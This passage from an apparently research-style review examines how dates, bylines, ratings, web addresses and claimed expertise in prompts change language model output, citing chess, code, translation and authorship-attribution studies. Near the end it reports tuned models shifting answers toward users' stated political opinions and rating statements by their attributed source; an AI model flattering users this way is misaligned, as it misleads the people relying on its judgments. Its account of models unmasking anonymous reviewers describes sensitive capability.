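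This modest result is closer to forecasting than anything in the prompting experiments. The model treated a year it had never seen as later than the years it had seen and adjusted its confidence accordingly, for about four years, which strict imitation of the last labelled year wouldn't do. But the training set was all news, so the study can't show whether a label would stop a model from writing fiction when its training data also contain novels set in 2029.

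Labels can also carry unintended information. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* gives the example of training data in which most texts with an author label are academic papers. A model trained on it might write in an academic style whenever the prompt names an author. Similarly, if only news sites supplied reliable dates, a date label might make any text read like news.

Later work has mostly used dates to keep future knowledge out of answers about the past. *TiMoE* (2025) combines language models trained on different periods and switches off those trained on periods after the date in question. Its best versions were about 3% more accurate on time-sensitive questions than models of similar size that had the date only in the prompt. This helps a model answer questions as of 2018, for example, but gives it no new information about later years.

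### Training on the direction of change

Hubinger and colleagues also proposed presenting the training data in chronological order. They thought a model that learned to predict the near future might predict further ahead if users chained its predictions, although errors could presumably build up.

Li and Flanigan built something close to this on a small scale. They started from GPT-2, an early base model, and used abstracts of computational linguistics papers from 2003 to 2019 as training data. They added a component that tracks how often, and in what contexts, each word appeared in previous years and predicts how much more or less likely it should be in the next. The word "pretrain", for example, became much more common after 2018. They adjusted their settings on 2020 abstracts and tested the models on abstracts from 2021, two years after the training data ended.

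On the 2021 abstracts, the best version had a perplexity of 19.8. GPT-2 trained on the same abstracts without information about time had a perplexity of 22.8, or 21.1 when trained on only the three most recent years. The gap was larger for content words, where the three perplexities were 82, 102 and 92, respectively. Information about the trend therefore helped more than training on only the latest text.

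Researchers in the field also rated 100 abstracts from each of several models without knowing which model had written them. They judged the topic to be new in 33% of the best model's abstracts and the method to be new in 50%. For GPT-2 trained on all years without information about time, the figures were 8% and 25%. The standard was generous, since anything that matched recent research counted as new. One abstract from the best model proposes finding relations between names by clustering word embeddings, which was not a new idea by 2021. The model had become better at predicting which subjects would be fashionable, but nothing in the results suggests that it had anticipated a discovery.

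An earlier version of their model predicted fairly well which words would become popular but used them in the wrong contexts. One of its abstracts begins with extracting information from text, then shifts its focus to summarising several documents at once. Li and Flanigan fixed the problem by adding a mechanism that weighs each fashionable word against the preceding text of the abstract. The first version illustrates surface association, since its vocabulary suited the date but didn't describe a single coherent paper.

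In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, and has a base and a tuned version. The researchers tested the base models on news headlines about public companies. The perplexity of the model with a 2020 cutoff rose steadily on headlines from after that year, and the other models showed the same pattern. Later text gets harder to predict as the world changes from what the training data describes, at least when the model isn't given a date.

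They also had each model label headlines from the year after its cutoff as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and compared the labels with the next day's returns. A one-standard-deviation difference in the tuned models' labels went with a difference of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the return, compared with only 4.9 for the base models. When the tuned 2024 model labelled the headlines from all years, including those it might have read about in training, the figure rose to 33.0. So the models with earlier cutoffs could make useful predictions about events they had never seen, but only one day ahead and when given the headline, which is a different skill from writing future news.

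Nobody gave these models a future date and asked for a page of text, although they are unusually well suited to that experiment because researchers can use dates that have since passed. A researcher could give the 2013 base model the top of a news page dated 2020 and compare its continuations with real pages from 2020 and with what people in 2013 had written about 2020. If the continuations were closer to the real pages than those from an undated prompt, the date would have produced some forecasting. If they were closer to the older predictions, the model would be imitating the writers of its own time. Models this small might do neither well.

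## Whether claimed expertise raises quality

A famous name, a high rating or a respected publisher at the top of a prompt could improve a model's output in several ways. The text might only sound more expert, with more technical vocabulary and a more confident tone. The model might attempt a task it otherwise wouldn't. Or its answers might be correct more often, which is what someone who wants better mathematics or code needs. Two impressive samples are rarely enough to tell which of these happened.

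### Attempting a task and doing it well

In the "ARC Technical Report" example, the label mostly affected whether the model attempted the task. Given only a title announcing a full solution to AI alignment, the tuned model that Hubinger and colleagues tested denied that a single solution exists and gave general advice about defining an AI system's goals. With the ARC label before the title, it wrote an introduction outlining a review of the problem, a comprehensive approach with principles and strategies, and a discussion of the implications. The introduction contains no solution, and someone without one could have written it.

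Labeling the document an ARC report changed what it appeared to contain. Hubinger and colleagues conclude only that the model apparently treats an ARC report as more likely to contain a solution to alignment, or at least a purported one. The base model davinci also seemed to treat the title without the label as unlikely to introduce a real solution, but this isn't evidence about how a base model responds to the label.

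The same problem affected the Oscar forecasts, where ChatGPT-4 named more winners in stories partly because it often declined to answer the direct question. Researchers can avoid this by using tasks with known answers and either making the model choose an answer or scoring only the questions it tried to answer.

### Claims of skill in plain words

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) reports a small test of French-to-English translation on two base versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, with 100 as the maximum. The simplest prompt put "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it. Another gave the phrase and then the line "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

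| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain "French:" and "English:", one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "Masterful translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The prompt describing a masterful translator scored 3 points higher than the plain prompt on the smaller model and 0.4 lower on the larger one. Switching from OpenAI's format to the plain one, which makes no claim of skill, gained about 8 and 15 points respectively. Even the 3-point gain is hard to attribute to the claim, because the sentence about the translator also explains the task more fully than two labels do. A better control would keep the sentence and change "masterful" to "ordinary" or "careless". Reynolds and McDonell wanted to show that a well-worded prompt can do as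 well as a list of worked examples, and that examples can make results worse, rather than to isolate the effect of the claim. Given one example, the models sometimes treated it as the start of a continuing story.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. In the original study, the largest GPT-3, a base model, got the highest truthfulness score, 58%, with a prompt labelled "helpful". People scored 94%. The other 42% of the model's answers were false and informative, and many of them repeated popular misconceptions. The study scored informativeness separately because a model can avoid saying anything false by saying very little, so a rise in truthfulness alone might only mean that the model said less.

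Larger models were generally less truthful, which makes sense if they are better at predicting what people write, since people often write things that aren't true. Even when a prompt calls for good answers, the model has still learned from all the pages on which the misconception is the usual answer, and here the best prompt still left a gap of 36 points.

### Ratings at the top of a chess game

Chess allows a better test, because a model can win or lose games against opponents of known strength. Text records of games usually start with a header giving the players' names, ratings and the result, followed by the moves. Elo ratings measure playing strength and normally run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). If a model infers from the header who is playing, it should play better under a grandmaster's name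 than under a beginner's.

Most of the published chess games come from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text but has had instruction tuning, so it isn't a base model. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) gave the model a header listing Garry Kasparov rated 2900 and Magnus Carlsen rated 2800. Carlini says the ratings don't matter much but ran no comparison to check.

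*Debunking the Chessboard* compared the effect of two game headers on a model's chess. The model played 439 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to several levels well below its full strength. One header described a world championship match between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The other described an ordinary tournament in Rennes between "MVL, Magnus", rated 2737, and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2612, two invented players whose names combine those of real grandmasters. At temperature zero, the model's estimated rating was 1742 with the first header and 1752 with the second, counting any game with an illegal move as a loss. The difference is well within the uncertainty Acher gives for the model's rating, about 50 points either way. Raising the temperature to 0.8 had a much larger effect, lowering the estimate to 1519.

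This is good evidence that Carlsen's name has no special effect, but the test covers a narrow range. Both headers claim grandmaster strength, with ratings of 2737 and 2885, so a large difference in play was unlikely. A header with two players rated 1200 would have been much more informative. The result does show how limited the effect of a high claimed rating can be, since the model played more than a thousand points below the rating beside Carlsen's name.

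Both headers also said that White had won. In 49 of the games, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a White victory, instead of a move. It was playing Black in 48 of these. Acher suggests that those 48 cases resemble resigning, because White was clearly winning in 44 of them. The result in the header may also have contributed. Changing the names tests only one of the several pieces of information in a header.

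The training data may explain why the ratings had so little effect. OpenAI stated that GPT-4's pretraining included only chess games by players rated 1800 or higher (quoted in Willison, 2024). If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, it had few games by weak players from which to learn what a low rating means. Removing bad examples from the training data should raise the average standard, but it also removes the contrast that would make a label useful.

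*ChessGPT* (2023) reports a similar result for ChessGPT-Base, a base model specialised in chess. The model had to choose a move suited to a stated rating, but its scores hardly changed with the rating. The study suggests that the model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings. The model may also have been too weak to play any better, even if it correctly inferred that the player was strong.

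### Training a model on reliable ratings

A rating in the prompt can control how a model plays chess when the model has been trained to connect ratings with play. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) kept a strong chess network unchanged and added a language model to read a written prompt. They trained the connection between the two on human games from Lichess. Each prompt was a template filled in with facts about the game, such as the players' real ratings, the time limit and the opening. Some templates omitted some of these facts, so the system also had to handle incomplete descriptions. The trained system's choice of moves varied continuously with the rating in the prompt.

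This is the clearest case of a skill label working as intended, but Siu and Istead measured how well the system predicts human moves, not how well it plays. If a player rated 1000 made a blunder, the system scores well by predicting the blunder. The underlying network was also already a strong player without any prompt, so the label selected among ways of playing that the network was already capable of. The system only chooses moves, so the result applies to base language models by analogy at best.

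Rating labels for the strongest play have the fewest training examples. On Lichess, a rating of 2500 is already higher than that of 99.6% of players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* points out that if every exact rating has its own label, few training games carry any one of them. Separate labels also don't indicate that ratings 5 points apart mean nearly the same thing while ratings 500 points apart don't. To use a rating higher than any in its training data, a model would have to extend the trend from lower ratings, which is harder than imitating players in that data.

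### When the text contradicts the label

Carlini also found that a grandmaster header failed completely in a game that began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The header named Kasparov and Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, but the model copied White by moving Black's king out too, one of the worst replies available.

The moves may have outweighed the header. But Carlsen has played this opening as a joke against another grandmaster, Hikaru Nakamura, and both moved their kings out, so the model may instead have predicted quite accurately what two grandmasters would do in such a game. If so, it treated the players as experts and still produced a terrible move, because experts don't always try to do their best work.

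A larger experiment by Carlini gave a model the same chess positions with different move histories. The positions came from several thousand puzzles taken from real games. A program found another legal sequence of moves leading to each position, usually an absurd one in which players gave away pieces for no reason. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the program's sequences as after the real ones. A chess engine would normally choose the same move in both cases, because the best move depends on the board.

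Carlini offers two explanations. The model may have inferred that the players were weak and continued at their level, as conditioning theory predicts. Or the strange moves may have made it lose track of where the pieces were. Testing the model on real games between beginners would help distinguish these explanations, because those games contain plenty of bad moves but are much less bizarre than the artificial histories.

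Computer code provides better-controlled evidence. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained to continue public code from GitHub. The models tested had no training in following instructions, so they count as base models. Each of 158 programming problems came with tests that check whether a solution works. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Typical bugs were an off-by-one count or a single wrong character, so the program often ran normally but gave a wrong answer.

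Codex was given three solved problems followed by a new one. The three solutions were correct in one version of the prompt and had bugs in the other. The new problem was not among the three and did not depend on them, so the model could have ignored the bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" to some prompts helped a little but didn't close the gap.

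This comparison is some of the best evidence for conditioning theory's account of quality. The two prompts have the same format and number of examples, and differ only in signs of how careful the programmer is. The three bugs are stronger evidence about the programmer than the explicit request for correct code, which is weak evidence. Larger models should also be better at noticing subtle bugs, which would explain why the gap grew with model size.

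Bugs might also disrupt the model because they are unusual, without any inference about the programmer. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. This difference is harder to interpret, because correct examples may be evidence of a good programmer, but they also show the model what a complete answer looks like.

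*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a larger effect, but it is weaker evidence that models infer a careless programmer. Here the bug was in the unfinished program that the model had to complete. On one set of problems, the share of working programs fell from between 41.1% and 54.9%, depending on the model, to between 0.5% and 3.1%. In about 90% of instances, though, the models' usual completions were the same as they would have been without the bug. Normal completions can fail simply because the code before them is buggy, so most of these failures don't require the model to infer a careless programmer. They suggest that it didn't react to the bug at all. Deleting the unfinished code and starting again raised the share of working programs, but only to between 3.9% and 9.3%.

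*Model See, Model Do* (2026) checked how often particular bugs and their fixes appeared in code models' training data. The models tended to write the bug even when the fix had appeared more often, so they do not simply repeat the more common version. But when the study compared the two versions by the lowest probability the model gave to any token in each, the fix scored higher. A model may therefore have information that favours the correct version and still write the wrong one. The study warns that it used bugs that people had found and eventually fixed, which may make the models look more prone to bugs than they are.

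### Web addresses as signs of quality

A web address is a more neutral sign of quality than a boast, because people don't normally put one on a page to impress the reader. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained two base models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. They trained one on ordinary pages throughout. For the other, they put the address of each page's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text for the first 90% of training, then used ordinary pages for the rest. This last stage was necessary because another model, trained only on pages with addresses, did badly when the prompt had none.

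For each of ten multiple-choice tests, the researchers made up a suitable web address without trying alternatives. For example, they used factquizmaster.com for a science test and socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the table shows the average score across the tests.

| Model | No address | Invented address |
|---|---|---|
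| Ordinary training | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Training with addresses | 56.7 | 57.2 |

These tests measure correctness without interference from refusals, since the model always has to choose an answer. The invented addresses made no real difference to the ordinary base model's average score, but they raised the other model's by half a point. That gain is probably a real effect, because the average varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1 when Gao and colleagues repeated the last part of the ordinary model's training on different data. Results on individual tests were less consistent. The address sciencestudyquiz.com lowered the score on an easy science test from 75.7 to 74.2 and raised it on a harder one from 44.1 to 44.6.

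In separate tests without worked examples, real addresses had larger effects on the model trained with addresses. The trivia website factmonster.com raised its score on a common-sense test from 54.7 to 60.9, while boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. The trivia site also raised scores on three other tests by 1.1 to 4.0 points, and the forum lowered all three. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues credit a gain of about 6 points to the invented factquizmaster.com, but their results show it for the real factmonster.com.

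The tests of real and invented addresses also differed in their worked examples, so they don't show that only real addresses help much. Five solved questions already show that the page is a quiz with correct answers, so an address can add little. Without them, the address may be the only sign of what kind of page it is. Testing both kinds of address with and without examples would separate the two effects.

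The same study shows that a label can change tone without improving accuracy. The models wrote short texts, prompted with either nothing or only the address en.wikipedia.org, and an automatic classifier rated how offensive the texts were. The Wikipedia address made the texts less offensive for both models, including the one with ordinary training, even though made-up addresses hardly affected that model's test scores.

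It is less clear how the invented addresses work. The model might infer that the site's writers check their facts, or the words "fact" and "quiz" in the addresses might make the words of quiz answers more probable. An address such as wrongquizanswers.com would be a useful control, because it contains quiz vocabulary but suggests wrong answers. The main benefit of training with addresses didn't depend on meaningful names. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score without an address in the prompt was still 56.7. They conclude that the addresses helped mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

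Developers could also label quality directly. Chen and colleagues suggested labeling training code by quality and then prompting the model with the highest label. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tried putting educational-quality scores in front of training documents and found no noticeable effect on how fast the model learned. Full web addresses did speed up learning, giving the same test results after 60 billion tokens of training as 100 billion without them. One likely reason is that a model can already judge a page's quality from its text, so a score adds little, but often can't tell where the text came from. This result concerns training speed and doesn't show whether a high score in the prompt would improve the answers. Gao and colleagues do cite earlier models, trained with similar scores, that wrote text people preferred when the prompt contained a high score. But people may prefer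 a text for its style, so this doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

### Expert personas in tuned models

People often begin a request to a chatbot by telling it that it is an expert. A tuned model takes this partly as an instruction, so its response is weaker evidence of how a base model treats a byline. Acher told GPT-4 that it was "a professional, top international grand-master chess player". It made an illegal move in 32% of its games against Stockfish. Its estimated rating was 1371 in games without illegal moves and 1305 overall, well below that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher didn't try other roles, so the persona may have helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still played far below grandmaster level.

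Lu's forecasting experiment also used expert personas. The script about two infallible forecasters made most models' forecasts worse, but it also changed the prompt's genre, so the claim of expertise may not have caused the decline.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the persona. To do that, a researcher would ask the same questions in the same format and change only the role, using a novice, a relevant expert and, as a control, an expert in an unrelated field. If both experts did equally well, any improvement over the novice would probably come from a general request for seriousness.

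### Invented journals and future prizes

Of these experiments, the use of invented web addresses comes closest to testing an invented journal. It suggests that a made-up journal name would probably have little effect on the accuracy of an ordinary base model, and perhaps a small effect on a model trained with reliable labels. The effect on style could be much larger.

A grand journal name might lower the quality of a base model's answers. Publishers of poor journals often choose impressive titles, so the model could associate an unfamiliar "International Journal of Advanced Discoveries" with weak work. A fair test would put journal names of about the same token length above the same problems: a leading journal, an obscure real one, a modest invented one and a grand invented one. Researchers would need to score the answers for correctness and, separately, for how expert they sound.

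Claims of future prestige are harder for a model to act on because no training document was written by somebody who had already won a prize in 2060, so the model can only imitate fiction and jokes about such people. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, more generally, a model predicting a counterfactual present can only show abilities that somebody in that present might plausibly have. Even if the model could do a task better than any human, a prompt wouldn't bring out that ability unless the model could infer an author capable of it. They suggest removing the information that makes such an author implausible from the training data, though the model might then learn to predict the filtering.

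### How far a stronger claim can help

Claiming expertise in a prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks, but a model's best writing may be much better than what it usually writes. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each, and found at least one working solution for 72.3% with 100 attempts each. A prompt that made those working solutions more probable could, in principle, more than double the single-attempt score. Claimed expertise would be unlikely to help with the problems the model never solved in 100 attempts.

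That gap is hard to close even with further training. Chen and colleagues trained Codex models on correctly written functions, which are much stronger evidence of good programming than any label. The models' single-attempt scores rose by 6.5 percentage points on average, and some of that gain may have come from learning new things.

According to conditioning theory, a stronger claim of expertise doesn't always produce better work, because it is also harder to believe. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen with a mathematics problem. The expected accuracy is the average of the accuracy if the claim is true and the accuracy if it is false, weighted by the probability of each.

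| Claimed author | Probability that the claim is true | Accuracy if true | Accuracy if false | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics graduate | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Mathematics professor | 60% | 85% | 50% | 71% |
| Fields Medallist | 20% | 95% | 50% | 59% |
| Winner of the 2070 Fields Medal | 1% | 95% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy is highest for the professor, because the claim is both fairly impressive and fairly believable. In the last row, accuracy when the claim is false is also lower, because the text is probably a joke or a story. The exact peak depends on the numbers, but accuracy is likely to decline somewhat whenever belief in the claim falls faster than the claimed skill rises. If models only follow surface associations, accuracy could stay level while the text sounds more and more expert.

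None of these experiments measures a base language model's quality across the whole range of claimed expertise. ChessGPT-Base performed about equally well across ratings, as did gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct under its two grandmaster headers. UniMaia responded to the full range of ratings, but only after training on true ones. The results give no sign that quality keeps rising with claimed expertise, and they don't directly show that it falls. Researchers could look for a peak by putting a series of bylines, from a first-year student to an impossible future prizewinner, above a few hundred problems that the model solves only some of the time.

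## How well models identify an author, and what a false byline does

A famous byline can change a model's output only if the model connects the name with a way of writing. Conditioning theory also requires that a model be able to estimate who wrote an unsigned text, or at least what kind of person did. Bayes' rule links the two abilities, because a text is evidence for an author to the extent that this author would be more likely than others to write it. If base models couldn't recognise authors at all, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

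### Two forum comments and GPT-4 base

janus tested the base version of GPT-4 on two comments from the same discussion on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote one, and Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI evaluation group METR, wrote the other. janus pasted in the text of a comment, added a line beginning "- comment by", and read the model's probabilities for the next token. The prompt didn't name the forum or list any candidates.

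For Gwern's comment, the model put about 92% on tokens that lead to "gwern" or "Gwern". For Barnes's comment, it put only about 6% on "Beth", which wasn't its top guess. But that was 1,098 times the probability of roughly 1 in 18,000 that it gave Barnes for a comment by someone else in the same discussion. Gwern's probability was only about 35 times higher for his own comment than for Barnes's, because it was already relatively high for Barnes's.

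The weaker base model davinci-002, which has the same training cutoff, did much worse. Its probability for each author rose only about fourfold on the author's own comment. GPT-4 base gave the right name 66 times as much probability as davinci-002 did for Gwern's comment and 576 times as much for Barnes's. This is what one would expect if author recognition improves as a by-product of better text prediction.

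Two comments are very little evidence, and Gwern, with more than 11,000 comments on the site, is about the easiest author to identify. The subject matter also helped. GPT-4 base assigned substantial probability only to people who post on LessWrong, so it had apparently inferred the forum from the content. janus thinks that few people write publicly about language models in such detail without sounding like academics, which leaves few candidates even before considering style. A reader of janus's results had tested GPT-3 on a wider group, using new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. The reader estimated its accuracy at about 10%, after a rough correction for tweets that mentioned their own author.

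### Base and tuned models on the same text

Tuned models have sometimes done worse on the same texts. Gwern collected their guesses for the two comments. ChatGPT-4's guesses for both were well-known figures such as Timnit Gebru and Yann LeCun, although neither writes much like Gwern or Barnes. Claude firmly attributed Gwern's comment to Gwern, and its guesses for Barnes's were two people from her professional circle. The prompt matters too, since another user got Gwern's name from GPT-4 in all ten tries with wording closer to plain text completion.

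The pseudonymous blogger dynomight ran a similar comparison with an unpublished post. Of ten tuned models, only Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave the right name, and five of the others guessed Scott Alexander, a more famous blogger. Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with the post followed by "Author:", wrote "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The odd spelling probably comes from a subscription form that used to appear on the blog. If so, the model was predicting the text that usually followed this blogger's writing, as base models are trained to do. The comparison is only suggestive, because it used one post and a handful of samples.

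Recognising a type of author is easier to test than recognising an individual. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict an author's gender from blog posts, and describes pretrained models as far better at this than people. Commercially tuned models didn't fully use this ability. Tuning may therefore hide some of a model's ability to infer authorship without removing it.

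Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, identified authors from the probabilities a model assigns to text, rather than by asking it for a name. A tuned model first rewrites each text in a neutral style. A second model then receives a candidate author's text in both versions, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and assigns a probability to the disputed text's original wording. If the candidate wrote both texts, the example should raise that probability. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best-scoring candidate was the real author for 70% to 89% of the texts in three collections of fiction, compared with 44% to 72% for a 1-billion-parameter model. On company emails, accuracy was a little over 20% with either model.

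This is close to what conditioning theory predicts, because evidence about the writer changes how likely the model is to produce a given wording. The neutral version already supplies the content, so the example should help mainly through style, though style and content are hard to separate completely. The study calls the second model a "foundational LLM", which suggests but doesn't confirm that it is a base model.

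### Frontier models and anonymous reviews

The largest test used only tuned models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, candidate list or other writing samples. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote each one, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

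These results remove most of the doubt that janus's two comments left about whether language models can identify an author. They don't show how much of the ability comes from pretraining, because the models had also been trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning helped most with slightly familiar authors. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. Its accuracy on very familiar users was about 90% at every setting, which looks more like immediate recognition.

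Recognition depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by previously inactive users. The researchers also gave it reviewers' names alone and asked it to rate how familiar each was from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Most people who write online are presumably closer to the reviewers rated 0, and for them a model can infer at most what type of person wrote the text.

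*Truesight*, a proposal for an author-identification benchmark, lists more mundane explanations for apparent successes, including names in the text, distinctive formatting and memorised authors. It recommends masking names and paraphrasing the text to test whether the model can still identify the author. Desai and colleagues did some of this. On 34 new papers about language processing, Opus 5.5 named at least one co-author for 76% when it had the full text. When it had only the title and abstract and was asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, it still named a co-author for 53%. With only five keywords, the figure was 12%. So for papers, much of the skill is knowing who works on what. Style mattered more for a set of private peer reviews, since paraphrasing them cut accuracy from about 41% to 15%.

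Under conditioning theory, topic and style are the same kind of evidence about where a text came from. The difference matters for false bylines, though, because a user who puts a mathematician's name above a student's exercise matches the topic but not the style.

Desai and colleagues also checked whether a name alone changes what a model writes. Opus 5.5 received a Reddit username and a forum, wrote two comments in that user's style, and later tried to name the author of each. It named the user from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated familiar and had identified from real comments. It did so for 4% of the familiar accounts it couldn't identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that were neither familiar nor identified. Recognition and imitation seem to draw on the same knowledge, as Bayes' rule would suggest. But the same model wrote and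 judged the comments, so it might have detected quirks that no human reader would connect with the user.

### When the byline should win

Suppose a text carries one person's name but reads like somebody else's work. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the byline is genuine equal the odds before reading the text, divided by how many times more likely the text would be if the other person had written it. The table uses invented numbers to show the resulting probability that the named person wrote it.

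| How often such bylines are genuine | Text favours someone else by 10 to 1 | Text favours someone else by 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 91% |

A byline should therefore outweigh the text when the text is short or generic, or when the name appears somewhere that is hard to fake. Once the text is long and distinctive enough, it should count for more. A factor of 1,000 is plausible, since a single comment produced a shift of about that size for Barnes. A name that forum software adds automatically might deserve 99.99% confidence, while a name typed above a homework exercise might deserve less than 50%.

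The table also shows why Barnes reached only 6% despite 1,098-fold evidence: she started from a very low probability. The text alone couldn't make up for that, but with a correct byline above the comment, even a weak model should assign her a very high probability.

How much weight a model gives to the text may depend on its training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained on artificial languages with and without labels for each document's source. Training with labels made a model worse at inferring the source from the text. That hardly mattered for long prompts, which contain plenty of evidence, but on short unlabelled prompts the model trained without labels did better. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found a similar pattern on web text. Training with web addresses improved test results when the prompt included five worked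 examples, but not when it included none. Putting true author labels on every training document might make a model rely more on bylines and less on the text.

### Improbable prompts and typical people

The best description of how a base model handles conflicting evidence again comes from an informal report. janus reports that GPT-4 base could often infer a lot about janus when given more than a couple of paragraphs of janus's careful writing. With less text, it made systematic errors, assuming that janus was closer to a common "type of guy", such as someone more fanatical, more naive about the risks of AI, or more conventionally educated. These errors mostly disappeared as janus wrote more. A model that combines a prior with evidence should behave this way, because the prior has more influence when there is little text. Present-day imitation would also produce stereotypes from short prompts,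 but it doesn't explain as well why longer prompts lead to an accurate picture of one unusual person.

GPT-4 base also tended to keep its existing interpretation of a prompt when new material didn't fit. With earlier base models, janus could generally change a story's direction by choosing among samples or inserting something unlikely, and the model would work the contradiction into the story, sometimes by making the story more surreal. If the text contained flaws that nothing in the story explained, GPT-4 base might stop continuing it normally and instead output a complaint about the gibberish or end the document. Gwern, replying to janus, suggested that training on more and better data had given the model sharper priors, so it extracted more from every detail of a prompt, including details the user hadn't intended.

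If that is right, false bylines should work less well on stronger base models, because those models will detect more mismatches between the text and the name. But janus had not received permission to publish the outputs, and none of these observations comes from a controlled test of a byline. A model could also resist a single odd sentence because it copies the dominant pattern in its context, without inferring anything about the author.

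### Experiments that swap the byline

Controlled experiments that swap bylines mostly measure a tuned model's opinion of a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Thirteen models from commercial providers chose which version better matched the intended style. They picked the AI version 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels, and 64% with reversed labels. The 34-point difference between the two labelled conditions came entirely from the byline. Among 556 people, the same difference was 14 points.

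The models showed much the same bias when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", which suggests that Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Prestige did matter in *Prestige over merit* (2025), where models acting as peer reviewers gave the same papers lower quality scores when the authors appeared to come from less prestigious institutions. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that naming an Austrian party as the source of a political statement changed how models labelled it. With the centre-left party's name attached, they were 6.7 percentage points more likely to call the statement positive.

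Bayesian reasoning can justify some of this, since an author's reputation is relevant evidence when a passage is hard to judge. It can't justify all of it, because a reader with the whole text should need the name less. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, give an example in which the attribution outweighed the text. DeepSeek Reasoner, a tuned model, rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning stressed that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

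The model had detected the mismatch between the author and the text. Under the conditioning theory, it could have inferred that the author was a dissident or that the label was false. Instead it rated the statement lower. But the prompt asked it to rate its agreement, not to guess who the author was, and a tuned model has little reason to dispute what the user tells it.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) set up a conflict more deliberately, using the user's identity in place of a byline. They gave 13 tuned models a news item, a description of the user's political group and a first-person opinion, then scored the replies from -10 (left) to +10 (right). Almost every model usually moved towards the stated opinion. But when a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-wing view, GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8 points to the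 right and Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9. GPT-OSS is the better example of a label outweighing the text, because Kimi tended to move away from a stated opinion even when it had no information about the user. The models most affected by identity tended to be least affected by opinion (rank correlation -0.76). A single rule for weighing evidence wouldn't obviously produce such opposite patterns, though tuning could.

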